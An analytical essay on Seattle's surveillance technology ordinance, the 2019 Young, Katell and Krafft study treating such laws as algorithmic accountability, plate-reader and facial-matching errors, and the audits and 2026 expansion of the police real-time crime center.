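# Young, Katell and Krafft on city surveillance law as algorithmic accountability

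## Seattle's surveillance ordinance and the 2019 study

Since 2017, Seattle's city departments have needed the city council's approval before acquiring surveillance technology. The law, Ordinance 125376, covers technology such as street cameras, license plate readers and tools for extracting data from phones. It does not contain the word "algorithm". In *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2019) asked whether governments could nonetheless learn from such laws how to oversee algorithms.

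Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft were then studying how cities regulate the technology they use. Other scholars had been warning that algorithmic systems could discriminate. An algorithmic system here means technology that processes data to produce a match, prediction, recommendation or decision, rather than only recording it. The warnings had stirred interest in algorithmic accountability, meaning arrangements under which the people who use such a system must explain it, answer questions about it and face consequences. Cities had already passed surveillance laws, and many of the technologies those laws covered had algorithmic parts. An automated license plate reader (ALPR), for example, is a camera with software that reads plates and checks them against lists. People who wanted to regulate algorithms could therefore study these existing laws, even if legislators had written them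 with other concerns in mind.

### From equipment to software

Concern about surveillance in Seattle began with hardware. The recitals of Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 124142* (2013), the city's first surveillance law, cite the acquisition of drones and the installation of video cameras along the waterfront and downtown, both with little public process. The police had also spent a $3.6 million federal grant on a wireless mesh network with dozens of cameras and 158 access points. According to Madison Park Times' *Seattle Council updating legislation regulating surveillance technology*, civil liberties groups feared that the network could track people's wireless devices. The police switched it off until the council could approve a privacy policy, but the council never approved one, and in 2018 the city paid $150,000 to take the network down.

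The council passed the 2013 law by nine votes to none. Departments now needed council approval to acquire "surveillance equipment" and, before deploying it, approval of their operating rules. But the law covered only equipment capable of capturing or recording data, such as images or audio. It also let departments skip the procedure when they used equipment temporarily in a criminal investigation with reasonable suspicion, except for cameras mounted on drones.

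Software that searches what people have already posted online did not fit that definition well. In 2016 it came out that the Seattle Police Department had quietly acquired two such products, the social media monitoring tools Geofeedia and Babel Street. The recitals of Seattle City Council's *CB 118930* (2017), the bill that became Ordinance 125376, cite public concern over these purchases as proof that a law about equipment was inadequate. ACLU of Washington (2017), the state affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, complained more broadly that city agencies had kept acquiring increasingly powerful tools without public input despite the 2013 law.

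The replacement ordinance covers any electronic device, software program or hosted software whose design or primary intended use is surveillance. It defines surveillance as observing or analysing the movements, behaviour or actions of identifiable people in a way reasonably likely to raise concerns about civil liberties, free speech or association, racial equity or social justice. A person counts as identifiable if license plate data, combined with any other record, could reveal who they are. Because the definition includes analysis, it covers software that records nothing itself. Whether the law applies to a product depends on the product's purpose, regardless of how it works internally.

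The ACLU called the new law the strongest of its kind in any American city, but also a first step. The council had left rules on acquiring and sharing surveillance data for a later ordinance because the police insisted on it. Departments must describe their plans for sharing data when they seek approval for a technology, but the ACLU wanted rules for the data itself, whatever its source.

The council passed the ordinance on 31 July 2017 and Mayor Ed Murray signed it on 2 August. City reports date it to 1 September, the day it took effect.

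### How a technology gets through the law

The police department's closed-circuit television (CCTV) cameras, which the council approved in October 2024, are a useful example because they were new and had to go through every stage.

Before a department may acquire non-standard technology, its staff submit an assessment, which the city's information technology department uses to determine whether the product is surveillance technology. The Chief Technology Officer, who heads that department, sends the council a quarterly list of these determinations. A department may rely on a determination that its product is not surveillance technology, but the council can overrule it at any time. The police cameras fairly clearly qualified as surveillance technology. The law exempts cameras on city property used solely for security, but these were meant to monitor streets and sidewalks in places with concentrated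 gun violence, human trafficking and persistent felony crime.

Most products leave the procedure at this first stage. Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) covers 104 technologies and projects, 90 of which were not surveillance technology. Thirteen police items were surveillance technology, but eleven fell under an earlier approval and two under an exemption. Only a set of drones for the Fire Department needed a new approval. The department had explained that the drones would stream live video without recording it or identifying anyone, but the reviewers still found reasonable concerns about civil liberties. The rest of the procedure depends on this initial decision, which city staff make before the public is involved.

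A department whose product does count as surveillance technology must then write a Surveillance Impact Report (SIR). The ordinance lists what goes into it:

- what the technology is, what data it is likely to generate and what it can do, including foreseeable capabilities beyond the proposed use;
- what the department wants it for, with any evidence of the benefits;
- a use and data management policy, which sets out who may use the technology and when, what legal standard they must meet first, how the department will store and delete the data, who may see them, which other bodies will receive them, and how staff will learn the rules;
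- what community engagement has taken place and what the department plans, with figures on who attended, all comments and the department's replies;
- how the department has taken account of possible effects on civil liberties and on communities of colour and other marginalised groups, with a plan to mitigate them;
- what the technology will cost, from purchase to auditing, and whether a vendor or another government is offering subsidies or free products.

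The list is demanding, particularly the first item, which requires departments to consider more than their own plans. The list does not specifically require a technology's error rates or the data a vendor used to develop it.

Before the request goes to the council, the department must hold at least one community meeting where people can comment, and it must reply to the comments in writing. Under the ordinance, meetings should be accessible, be announced in several languages, and be held in the communities that the acquisition would affect. They should also gather information about unequal effects on disadvantaged groups. For the first SIRs, in autumn 2018, the city held five meetings and took comments by online survey, email and post over four weeks. That account comes from Judge and Jones (2020), *Annual Surveillance Usage Review for 2018*, a letter to the council from Seattle's Inspector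 General for Public Safety and its City Auditor.

The final draft then goes to the Community Surveillance Working Group. Its seven members, four appointed by the mayor and three by the council, write an assessment of how the technology could affect privacy and civil liberties. At least five of them must represent organisations that serve or defend groups historically subject to disproportionate surveillance. The code, as quoted in the City of Seattle's *Surveillance Working Group Announcement*, gives the group six weeks, and it can ask the council for two more. If the group has not produced an assessment after eight weeks, the council may proceed without one. The group cannot block a technology, but the Chief Technology Officer responds to its recommendations in writing.

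That power lies with the council, which votes on each approval as an ordinance. The text for the police cameras, City of Seattle's *An Ordinance relating to surveillance technology implementation*, shows what the council can do with such a vote besides saying yes. The cameras belonged to a pilot project that would join them to a real-time crime center, a police unit that brings camera feeds and other data together in one software platform. The council accepted the SIR, and also:

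- required the police to report on evaluations of the project at the end of 2025 and of 2026;
- required a yearly count of the subpoenas, warrants and public disclosure requests for the footage;
- asked the police to write into the software contract that the vendor must notify them of any warrant or subpoena for the center's data and hire lawyers to challenge it;
- told the police to study whether cameras would suit other parts of the city, such as the Alki and Harbor Avenue areas.

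The last of these conditions favours more surveillance, so conditions need not be restrictions. The ordinance also released $1.5 million that the council had withheld in the 2024 budget until it passed another ordinance authorising the spending. The council could withhold the money under its budget powers, independently of the surveillance law.

After approval, the department may use the technology only as the SIR allows. A material change in its purpose or manner of use requires another ordinance, as does an upgrade that materially extends what the technology can do. Routine patches and like-for-like replacements do not require one. Each year the Inspector General reviews the police department's use of surveillance technology, and the City Auditor reviews other departments' use. Both reviews cover how often departments use the technology, with whom they share data, what it costs and whom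 it may harm. The Inspector General must also examine how the police use surveillance technology to analyse patterns and predict the behaviour of suspects, individuals or groups, which is the closest the ordinance comes to addressing algorithms. The Chief Technology Officer reports each year on whether the law is serving the city's racial equity goals.

If a department violates the ordinance, the Chief Technology Officer must order it to stop acquiring or using the technology or its data. A person who was surveilled by the city and injured by a material violation may also sue, after giving the city written notice and 90 days to correct the violation. That person can ask a court for an injunction, a declaration or an order to comply, but the ordinance does not list money damages as a remedy.

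### Exemptions and the master list

The ordinance classes several technologies as surveillance technology but exempts them from the approval procedure: body-worn cameras, cameras in or on police vehicles, traffic-violation cameras authorised by state law, cameras that only protect city property or infrastructure, and systems that monitor only city employees. The definition of surveillance technology excludes information that people knowingly and voluntarily provide, or could clearly have opted out of providing. The municipal court and the public library are also exempt. In an emergency with an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a department may acquire technology without approval, but must stop using it when the danger ends.

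The larger problem in 2017 was the surveillance technology the city already owned. The council let departments keep using it while they sought retroactive approval. Each department had to list its technologies, and the Chief Technology Officer had to combine the lists into one master list within 90 days of the law taking effect. Judge and Jones record that the council received the list on 30 November 2017, the ninetieth day, with 28 technologies on it; a 29th was added in 2019. City Light (the electricity utility), Transportation, Fire and Police owned the original 28.

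Departments then had to bring at least one technology a month to the council, which would have taken more than two years at the minimum pace. The process took longer than that, and the working group was still on the last group of technologies in 2021, though the City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* now shows every group as approved. The police plate readers went through this process, and the City of Seattle ordinance approving them refers to the same SIR, community review and working group assessment that a new purchase would need. But the council was deciding about a system the police were already using, so refusal would have meant taking it away.

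### What has changed since 2017

The 2017 ordinance only required the executive branch to convene a temporary workgroup to recommend how the council might draw on community expertise. Ordinance 125679, a 2018 amendment, created the permanent working group, according to the City of Seattle's *Surveillance Advisory Working Group* page. The amendment also let departments submit their requests in batches, reset deadlines that had slipped during a change of mayor, and required the city to post the quarterly determination lists online.

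It seems to be the last amendment to chapter 14.18 of the municipal code, which contains the ordinance. The 2024 camera ordinance still cites it as the latest change to the section on council approval. Since then the council has tended to alter the terms for particular technologies. On 31 March 2026 it voted 8–0 for a rule that can make the police pause data collection by plate readers and CCTV for 60 days. The pause applies if the mayor or police chief believes that the data are being used for civil immigration enforcement or are threatening access to reproductive or gender-affirming care, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle City Council Passes Bills Limiting Immigration Inquiries, Surveillance Use* (2026). The bill amends two earlier ordinances and not the chapter, according to its title on the agenda reproduced in tldrgov's *Public Safety Committee* (2026). In November 2026 the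 council was considering further legislation to restrict the rollout of cameras in three neighbourhoods, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle residents express concerns over CCTV rollout* (2026).

### Similar laws in other cities

Seattle was an early adopter among the more than fifteen American cities that had surveillance ordinances by late 2018, according to *Privacy Localism* (Rubinstein, 2018). All of these ordinances required local police to publish rules for their surveillance technology, and some also required council approval before a purchase. Ira Rubinstein, a privacy scholar at New York University, attributes the trend partly to gaps in federal and state law. The constitution and existing statutes offer weak protection against surveillance in public places, and federal and state privacy laws do not cover the records that local agencies hold. Public scrutiny of abusive policing added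 to the pressure for local laws. Support also came from different political camps. The Tenth Amendment Center (2017), which campaigns against federal power, welcomed Seattle's law as a first step against a national surveillance state.

Berkeley, Oakland, Cambridge, Nashville and some much smaller places also have such ordinances, though the details vary. The City of Lawrence's *Regulation and Procedures for Surveillance Technology* (2018) exempts manually operated cameras not meant for secret use, and devices such as night vision goggles that cannot record or transmit. The City of Sebastopol's *Surveillance Technology and Community Safety Ordinance* provides for council review and impact reports. It also protects whistleblowers, prohibits secret contracts and bans certain technologies outright, none of which Seattle's 2017 ordinance does.

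### The study's claims

Young and colleagues took Seattle as their main case and surveyed efforts in five other cities. They identified three features of these laws as relevant to overseeing algorithms: processes for describing a technology in detail, for engaging the public, and for deciding which uses are acceptable. In Seattle, these correspond roughly to the descriptive part of the SIR, the community meetings with written replies, and the use policy that binds a department once the council has voted.

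They argue that these features help reveal disparate impacts, meaning effects that fall harder on some groups than on others, even though nobody designed the laws with algorithms in mind. This is persuasive as a reading of the ordinance, which addresses such effects at nearly every stage. It was harder to assess in 2019 how well the stages worked in practice. Judge and Jones note that departments submitted no completed SIR to the council in 2018 and that the working group did not meet that year, so there were at most a few months of council decisions to learn from.

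The study's other main finding is less encouraging for anyone hoping to copy the model. Young and colleagues report that in "notable cases", government employees did not identify technologies under the law as reliant on algorithms or machine learning. The phrase gives no rate and could describe only a handful of cases, but even a handful would matter to a legislator. Because its test was surveillance, Seattle's ordinance could cover a plate reader even if nobody at the police department thought of it as an algorithm. A law that covered "algorithmic systems" and relied on staff to report them would have missed the plate reader if staff didn't recognize it as one.

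The study recommends that law and policy distinguish more finely between types of analytic and information systems, so that staff have a more definite guide than the word "algorithm". It also recommends building risk assessment tools into how cities carry out surveillance laws. Both measures are meant to make the algorithmic parts of a technology visible to politicians and residents, who can hardly question a department about a component that its own staff have not noticed.

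## When a surveillance technology is also an algorithmic system

The phrase "notable cases" doesn't specify which technologies Seattle's staff failed to recognise as algorithmic. The researchers name two in another paper, *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020): automated license plate readers and booking photo comparison software, which compares an image of a person with police booking photographs. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) reports that the staff who carried out the ordinance considered none of the surveillance technologies in their portfolio algorithmic, even though several used machine learning. Staff focused instead on data collection and privacy. Because "none" is a stronger claim than "notable cases" but rests on the same research, it is safer to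 rely on the two named examples.

The argument that this matters for oversight runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of the technologies that Seattle regulates as surveillance rely on machine learning. Plate readers use it to recognise characters, and booking photo software uses it to recognise faces.
2. The staff who review these technologies think of them as ways to collect data.
3. Reviewers ask about the risks they recognise. If they have data collection in mind, they will ask how long the city keeps the data and who can see them.
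4. So errors and bias in the analysis can get through a review without anyone asking about them.

Booking photo software is the simplest example. Katell and colleagues cite evidence that facial recognition is biased by race and gender. A police department could store every photograph securely, delete each one on schedule, and still arrest the wrong person because the software matched the wrong face.

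These technologies clearly use machine learning, and the study reports how staff saw them. The claim that people overlook the risks of a system they have put in the wrong category is weaker. A police officer can know that a machine may misread a license plate without thinking of it as an algorithm, and Seattle's own paperwork on plate readers shows that the police did know.

### How a plate reader can be wrong

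The Seattle Police Department's *2018 Surveillance Impact Report* (2019) on patrol cars with plate readers describes the process in enough detail to follow it from camera to police stop:

1. **Capture.** Infrared cameras on the patrol car photograph plates as they come into view.
2. **Character recognition.** Software turns each photograph into a string of letters and numbers.
3. **Matching.** The software compares the string with a "hot list" from state and FBI databases, which includes stolen vehicles and vehicles wanted in connection with felonies. The police load a new list twice a day.
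4. **Alert and checks.** If the software finds a match, it sounds an alert and shows which list the match came from. The officer compares the photograph with the software's reading, then asks a dispatcher whether the vehicle really is on the list. Only after both checks may the officer act.

Only the first step is data collection in the ordinary sense. The rest is analysis. The police clearly anticipated one way it can fail, since the officer's visual check is meant to catch misread characters, but they gave less thought to measuring such failures. Officers may record that an alert was a misread but don't have to, so their notes can't be used to calculate a reliable error rate.

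A second kind of error can occur even when the software reads every character correctly. Suppose a car from Washington has the same plate number as a stolen car from Oregon. The hot list contains stolen vehicles from the whole country, so if the software ignores the issuing state, it will report a match. The officer looks at the photograph and sees that the characters are right. The dispatcher looks up the number and finds a stolen car. Unless one of them also compares the states, the police may stop an innocent driver despite both checks.

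This example is hypothetical, but the SIR gives some reason to take it seriously. It lists the data the system collects, which are the plate image, the software's reading of the number, the date, the time and the location. It does not list the issuing state separately, although a person could usually see it in the photograph. Katell and colleagues include unwarranted police stops among the documented harms of plate readers.

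A reviewer who thinks of the plate reader as a camera will be satisfied that the police delete unneeded data after 90 days and log every user. These are good safeguards, but they do not help the driver from Washington. To find that problem, a reviewer has to consider how the software decides that two plates are the same. The argument is therefore stronger for faulty matches than for misreadings, which are obvious to anyone who has used the equipment.

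The number of drivers exposed to such errors has also grown. The SIR covered eleven patrol cars, but by October 2025 the police had put plate readers on all their patrol cars, according to Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025), and each could scan thousands of plates an hour. The readings now go to the real-time crime center, where analysts can see them on a live map.

### What AI researchers count as AI

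If Seattle's staff put these technologies in the wrong category, there ought to be a right one. Krafft and colleagues looked for it by asking AI researchers. In 2019 they showed 98 of them pictures and descriptions of six technologies, four of them taken from the Seattle study, and asked how far they agreed that each was based on AI. They gave no definition. The shares who agreed at least somewhat were:

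- 93% for Siri, Apple's voice assistant;
- 80% for automated license plate readers;
- 74% for booking photo comparison software;
- 60% for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner;
- 11% for forward-looking infrared cameras;
- 0% for binoculars.

The low scores make sense. Binoculars enlarge a scene and an infrared camera turns heat into a picture, but a person still has to interpret what they show. A plate reader gives its user a conclusion, such as that a plate is on a particular list, and that conclusion can be wrong even if the picture is perfect.

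Seattle's ordinance does not make this distinction. It excludes ordinary binoculars because they are neither electronic devices nor software, but it covers both infrared cameras and plate readers. The Seattle Office of Inspector General's *Consolidated Risk Surveillance Usage Review 2024* puts both in a single list of ten technologies, along with the crime center's software. That is reasonable if the concern is watching people. But reviewers who ask the same questions about both will probably leave out the question of false matches, because it does not apply to infrared cameras, even though it is essential for plate readers.

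The survey partly supports the researchers' view that staff missed something. The participants were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists, though Krafft and colleagues replicated the results with a second group of 108 researchers recruited through social media and their own contacts. They did not put the same questions to city employees. A fifth of the specialists did not agree that plate readers were AI, and about a quarter did not agree that booking photo software was. The survey also asked about "AI", which is narrower than "algorithmic system". Someone could reasonably deny that a plate reader is AI and still accept that its software makes matches.

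Krafft and colleagues suspected that policy documents were adding to the confusion. They examined 40 documents on AI published by governments, companies and other organisations between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions they found, 57% emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. AI researchers tended to prefer definitions based on what a system does, such as achieving a goal or reasoning correctly. In a second survey, of 86 researchers, 65% chose a definition of that type as the best.

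The worry is that officials who expect AI to resemble a human mind will look out for future robots and miss the software they already own. This seems plausible, but it doesn't apply to every definition that mentions humans. One of the paper's examples, from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, describes AI as making computers do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Reading a licence plate and recognising a face would both qualify. The fifteen documents without any definition seem a bigger problem for an official who has to decide whether a particular product is covered.

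Krafft and colleagues wanted a definition that would cover current and future technologies, make sense to non-experts, and work in reporting and oversight procedures. They recommended the definition then used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives set by humans. A plate reader qualifies because it in effect recommends which cars the police should look at. All these results date from 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, and researchers and officials might answer differently now.

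### Does the ordinance already cover analysis?

A defender of Seattle's law could reply that labels hardly matter, because the law counts it as surveillance to "observe or analyze" identifiable people. This reply should work for a new purchase, such as software that finds people in video.

The reply is weaker when a technology changes after the council has approved it. The rule on upgrades applies to material changes in "surveillance capabilities", which Seattle City Council defined in 2017 as the ability to collect, capture, transmit or record data that someone could use for surveillance. The definition does not mention analysis. Suppose a city with street cameras adds software that can search their footage for a person in a red coat. The cameras still collect the same data, so on a literal reading their surveillance capabilities have not changed.

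This is a reading of the text and not a ruling by the city or a court, and the ordinance offers at least two other ways to bring such software under review:

- If the search tool is a separate product, it is a new software program for surveillance and needs approval of its own. This applies even if city staff write it themselves, because the ordinance defines "acquire" to include creating and developing.
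- If the tool arrives as an update to an approved product, it may still change the manner of use, and the department would then need another ordinance.

So the staff's understanding of the technology still matters a lot when it is updated, because they may not notice that searching footage by description is a different manner of use from watching it. Someone who thinks of the cameras as data collection may see only a more convenient way to look at the same footage.

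The real-time crime center, which opened in 2025, is a good test of this. It uses Fusus, a product of the police technology company Axon, to give officers access to more than 500 city and private cameras. The police may not use facial recognition, but *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (Barnett, 2026) reports that they do use a feature called object identification. It lets officers search for types of object, including vehicles, purses and clothes of a particular color. It doesn't always work. The police told outside auditors that it had returned a pigeon in a test search for a person in gray trousers and a gray shirt.

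This might harm a person in similar clothes. Barnett also describes a 2025 case in which a school's camera system, separate from Seattle's, mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun, and police handcuffed the 16-year-old holding it.

Whether object identification needed a new SIR depends on how the SIR for the crime center software described its use. The council approved that software separately in October 2024, so the police did not simply add the feature to old cameras. If the SIR included searching for objects and clothing, the police needed no further approval. If it covered only viewing and combining camera feeds, switching on object identification changed the manner of use, and the police should have gone back to the council.

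According to The Urbanist, one of the Community Surveillance Working Group's concerns before the vote was that police might use the software's object-related functions. This counts against the strongest version of the 2019 argument, because the group identified a risk in the software's analysis without a law telling it to look for algorithms. However, the group's members were community representatives, and the study's finding was about city employees.

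Features that Axon adds later may be harder to catch. Barnett reports that the company has committed to leaving new surveillance features off by default. They may therefore reach the police as settings that someone can switch on. Treating a new feature as a material update would not guarantee a full review, because the City of Seattle holds that material updates need not go through the same process as an initial SIR. When the police updated the SIR for the crime center software in 2025, the working group was notified but did not have to write a new assessment. The auditors have since asked for more transparency about surveillance features, according to KIRO 7's *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle’s Real-Time Crime Center* (2026).

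### What the first screening leaves out

All of this concerns products that the city's initial screening has classed as surveillance technology. Seattle Information Technology's *2025 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025) covers 57 reviews, of which only two found surveillance technology. One was GrayKey, a police tool for getting into locked phones, which fell under an existing SIR. The other was FlashCAM, a camera system for parks that responds to movement with a flash and a recorded warning. It was exempt because people would see a clear notice and could opt out. The reviews therefore led to no new SIRs.

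Reviewers fill out a form, first deciding whether the product meets the definition of surveillance technology. Further questions cover the collection of identifiable data, sharing with outsiders, civil liberties and unequal effects on disadvantaged groups. None covers accuracy or whether the software makes matches or predictions. When reviewers decided that a product did not meet the definition, as with the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, they marked all the further questions "N/A", including the one about disadvantaged groups.

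The results mostly look correct under the ordinance. The Department of Transportation's TransSuite software, for example, can adjust traffic signals in response to live conditions. It is plainly an algorithmic system, but its purpose is to manage traffic. The Fire Department's request for Amazon SageMaker is less straightforward, because it is a service for building and running machine learning models. Reviewers found that SageMaker was not surveillance technology, which is true of the service itself, but a model that the department built with it might be. If the model's purpose were surveillance, it would need separate approval, but staff would have to recognise this and submit it for review. If it made important predictions about people without counting as surveillance, the ordinance would not apply.

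### When a definition covers too much

Screening for algorithms as well as surveillance is an obvious response, but a broad definition would cover a lot of ordinary software. Katell and colleagues define an automated decision system (ADS) as a computerised algorithm that helps people make decisions or acts automatically. They accept that even Microsoft Excel could be part of one, and think such uses should be subject to oversight. They have a point, because a spreadsheet that ranks applicants for housing could do as much damage as a more sophisticated program. Seattle's screening form instead excludes technologies for everyday office use, an exemption that does not appear in the ordinance as passed in 2017.

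Algorithmic systems are hard to define because most software helps somebody decide something. In the same quarter, Seattle also reviewed EPANET, a program that models how water moves through pipes. Engineers use its predictions to design and repair water systems, so it seems to meet the OECD definition of AI that Krafft and colleagues recommend. Few people who worry about discrimination would want the city to hold public meetings about it. New York City's task force on automated decision systems also struggled to define them.

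Seattle's purpose-based test avoids much of this difficulty because it immediately excludes EPANET. But it also excludes a spreadsheet that ranks housing applicants, since ranking people on information they have provided is not surveillance.

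## Whether reports, public comment and council votes hold the city to account

A police department is accountable only if it has to explain what it does, someone can question the explanation, and bad answers have consequences. As written, Seattle's ordinance provides for all three. The police explain themselves in SIRs and later reports, residents and reviewers can question them, and the council or a court can impose consequences.

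Young and colleagues could say little in 2019 about how well these measures worked, because the council had hardly begun to decide on SIRs. Evidence from the years since shows what happens when a department wants a technology and other people object, though it has no bearing on whether staff recognised algorithms in 2019.

### Comments and objections

The slow start suited the departments, since they could keep using technologies they already owned until the council considered those technologies. But a department that wants a new technology has to wait to use it, so delay works against the department.

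The police were already using plate readers when the council approved them over the working group's objections. Approval did bring limits, because it made the safeguards in the SIR, such as deleting unneeded data and logging users, conditions of using the readers. The council's March 2026 rule on 60-day pauses added another limit, although the mayor or police chief has to trigger a pause.

In February 2023 the council unanimously approved six police technologies, and critics complained that it had ignored the public's comments. The vote doesn't prove that, because councilmembers could have read every comment and disagreed with all of them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they did. The ordinance requires the department to reply to the public and the Chief Technology Officer to reply to the working group, but neither of them votes on the approval.

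### The cameras, from approval to pause

The police cameras are a better test because the council could have refused them without taking away anything the police already had. The council approved them in October 2024 despite the working group's objections. In September 2025 it voted 7–2 to add cameras in the Stadium District, on Capitol Hill and in the Central District, and to connect the Department of Transportation's traffic cameras to the real-time crime center. By October 2026 the police had about 308 cameras running at 62 locations in the original pilot areas, according to *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* (Sundberg, 2026).

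The next check on the program came from an election. Katie Wilson had run for mayor on an anti-surveillance platform, and after she took office activists asked her to turn off every police camera. She left the existing ones on, but in March 2026 she postponed the new cameras on Capitol Hill and in the Central District and asked the Policing Project, a group at New York University (NYU) School of Law, to audit the system. The city installed the Stadium District cameras but ran them only during the World Cup that summer. The ordinance did not require Wilson to pause the expansion. The council had already approved it, and a mayor who supported the cameras could have gone ahead.

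Supporters of the cameras thought the pause was dangerous. Rantz (2026), in *Rinck moves to defund Seattle police surveillance cameras*, an article on a talk-radio station's website, points to a shooting at the Bite of Seattle festival on 26 July that killed three people. The police had no surveillance cameras they could use near Seattle Center, where it happened, and had to rely on other video. But Seattle Center is outside the three neighbourhoods that were due to get new cameras. The shooting may be an argument for a larger network, but it is weak evidence that postponing the planned cameras was dangerous.

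The council was also becoming less united. In August a divided committee voted to move $250,000 from the Capitol Hill cameras to "community violence interruption ambassadors" (Guzman, 2026, *Seattle City Council considers diverting CCTV funds to community programs*).

### What the reviewers found

The City Auditor and the Inspector General each published a report around the end of September 2026. Sundberg lists the main problems: the crime center was streaming traffic cameras without authorisation, federal agencies had access to traffic camera data, and the city lacked requirements and safeguards for the private cameras connected to the police system.

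The unauthorised feeds are the clearest case of practice departing from what the city had approved. The council had voted to let the center use traffic cameras, and someone there could easily have assumed that this covered all of them. An approval limited to certain feeds only works if somebody checks which ones are connected, and here somebody checked only after the feeds had gone live.

The Inspector General concluded that the police and city leaders "did not sufficiently consider integration of private cameras" when they developed and approved the SIRs for the cameras and the crime center software, according to Through the Static's *OIG analysis of Seattle’s surveillance systems finds gaps in guardrails* (2026). Barnett reports that the center can view more than 500 police, traffic and private cameras directly, and that the owners of about 900 more have agreed to share footage on request.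 This was a large omission, because the 308 police cameras are only about a fifth of the cameras whose footage the police might use. The Inspector General's criticism covers approval as well as drafting, so it also applies to the people who were supposed to question the SIRs.

Even these counts may leave out some police cameras. Sundberg cites reports from a local news site and an activist group that police have a camera on the roof of an arts building on Capitol Hill and several more on the East Precinct. The ordinance exempts cameras that only protect city property, so the precinct cameras might be lawful without council approval. That exemption seems harder to apply to the camera on the arts building.

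The Policing Project published its audit on 9 November 2026. The auditors took no position on whether the crime center should continue or expand, as KIRO 7 reported. They thought the city had a solid foundation for governing the center but also significant gaps, including a lack of formal written policies on how long to keep data and when the police may use the system. Their 19 recommendations included:

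- requiring a warrant before the police go back through footage to trace someone's past movements, except in an emergency;
- ending the indefinite storage of some footage;
- setting clearer rules for requests from outside agencies;
- fixing the problem of AI searches that leave no log, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026).

The missing logs matter particularly for algorithmic accountability. If the police search for a person in gray trousers and the software returns the wrong person, a log would let an auditor find the search and ask what the officer did next. Without logs, nobody can count the false matches or check whether they affect some groups more than others.

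The auditors did not analyse cybersecurity, and Sundberg notes that the Policing Project has a stated interest in regulating police technology rather than banning it. The lack of a recommendation to shut the center down therefore does not show that the center is safe.

### The decision to go ahead

Wilson announced on 10 November, the day after the audit came out, that the expansion would proceed. The city would turn the Stadium District cameras back on immediately and install the others. It would spend the next several months working through the recommendations, including those on storage and access, according to KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026). Attanasio (2026), in *Seattle Mayor Expands Police Camera Surveillance Today*, reported that new safeguards would take four to six months. Wilson's office said the Inspector General would begin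 unscheduled spot checks in 2027.

The order of these steps is odd. Wilson had paused the expansion to ask questions about data security and civil liberties. The auditors answered that if the center continued, it should follow their recommendations. The city could have adopted the easier ones, such as a time limit on stored footage, before it switched on more cameras.

Wilson's announcement left out the warrant requirement. Barnett (2026) reports in *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help* that the mayor, when asked why, said the police do not use the center to track people after the fact, and that a police spokesman agreed. This seems to conflict with the audit, which, according to Barnett, found that officers at the center do go back through footage to follow suspects' movements. The two sides may mean different things by tracking, since the spokesman was talking about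 following a person from camera to camera. But if the police really don't do this, a warrant requirement would not hinder them. The spokesman said the current technology makes it cumbersome, and a software update could change that.

The other main worry was access by federal agencies. Anyone can ask for footage through a public records request, anonymously and without giving a reason. Wilson promised to shut the cameras down for at least 60 days if law enforcement made a request that the city could not legally refuse. A shutdown would stop the city from collecting more footage, but it would not protect the footage covered by the request. The promise also would not help if law enforcement asked anonymously, because the city would not know who was asking.

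Councilmember Alexis Mercedes Rinck, who had voted against the 2025 expansion, proposed a budget amendment to get some safeguards in place sooner. It would hold back up to $400,000 until the city met three conditions. Analysts would need a case number or justification to view cameras, users would need both to search plate reader data, and the city would need criteria for connecting private cameras. KIRO 7 describes the money as being released once the conditions were met, though Rantz calls the amendment defunding the cameras. The council passed its 2027–28 budget 7–2 later in November (KIRO 7, *Seattle City Council passes budget 7-2, including $350M for affordable housing*, 2026), but what became of Rinck's conditions can't be determined from the vote on the whole budget.

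### What the police report about results

A council weighing privacy against safety needs to know how much safety it is getting. The Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026) examined 220,000 responses to 911 calls over the center's first nine months and found that officers were three times as likely to arrest the offender when they worked with the center's staff.

The sample is large, but the center's staff do not join calls at random. If they mostly help with serious crimes that are still in progress, or with crimes in places that have cameras, those calls might lead to more arrests anyway. To know what the center adds, the analysts would have to compare similar calls with and without its help.

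The police also define "support" very loosely. They say the center assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025 and that its support helped to close ten of them. But the NYU auditors found that "support" meant any action by an analyst, such as checking a single camera, whether or not it produced anything useful. The auditors called the evidence that this kind of surveillance helps to solve or prevent crime "thin". Wilson acknowledged that no one had run a controlled experiment, but was persuaded by conversations with officers and by the argument that a short-staffed department needs the help. That judgment may be reasonable, but it relies on testimony from the people who use the system.

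A public dashboard was supposed to make this easier to judge. In the 2024 SIR for the crime center, the police promised one that would show where cameras were recording and how many arrests, warrants, recovered stolen vehicles and other police actions resulted. It went live in December 2026. Barnett (2026), in *Police Surveillance Dashboard Lacks Detail*, found that it showed 4,708 "events" involving cameras so far that year, where an event is any occasion on which the center's staff helped in some way. Users can sort the events by police precinct and by four outcomes:

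- an arrest;
- assistance rendered;
- a report without an arrest;
- contact with a person in crisis without a report.

The dashboard doesn't separate police cameras from private ones or those of other agencies, or show whether a camera contributed to an arrest or an analyst merely looked at it. It gives the public more information than they had before, and outsiders can compare it with a written promise. But someone deciding whether Capitol Hill needs cameras would learn very little from it.

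### A state law with firmer limits

In 2026, Washington's legislature set binding limits on license plate readers by law, partly for fear that federal immigration agents would misuse the data. Sundberg (2026) reports in *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* that Seattle suspended its readers to comply. Only months earlier, the police had finished putting readers on all their patrol cars with the council's approval.

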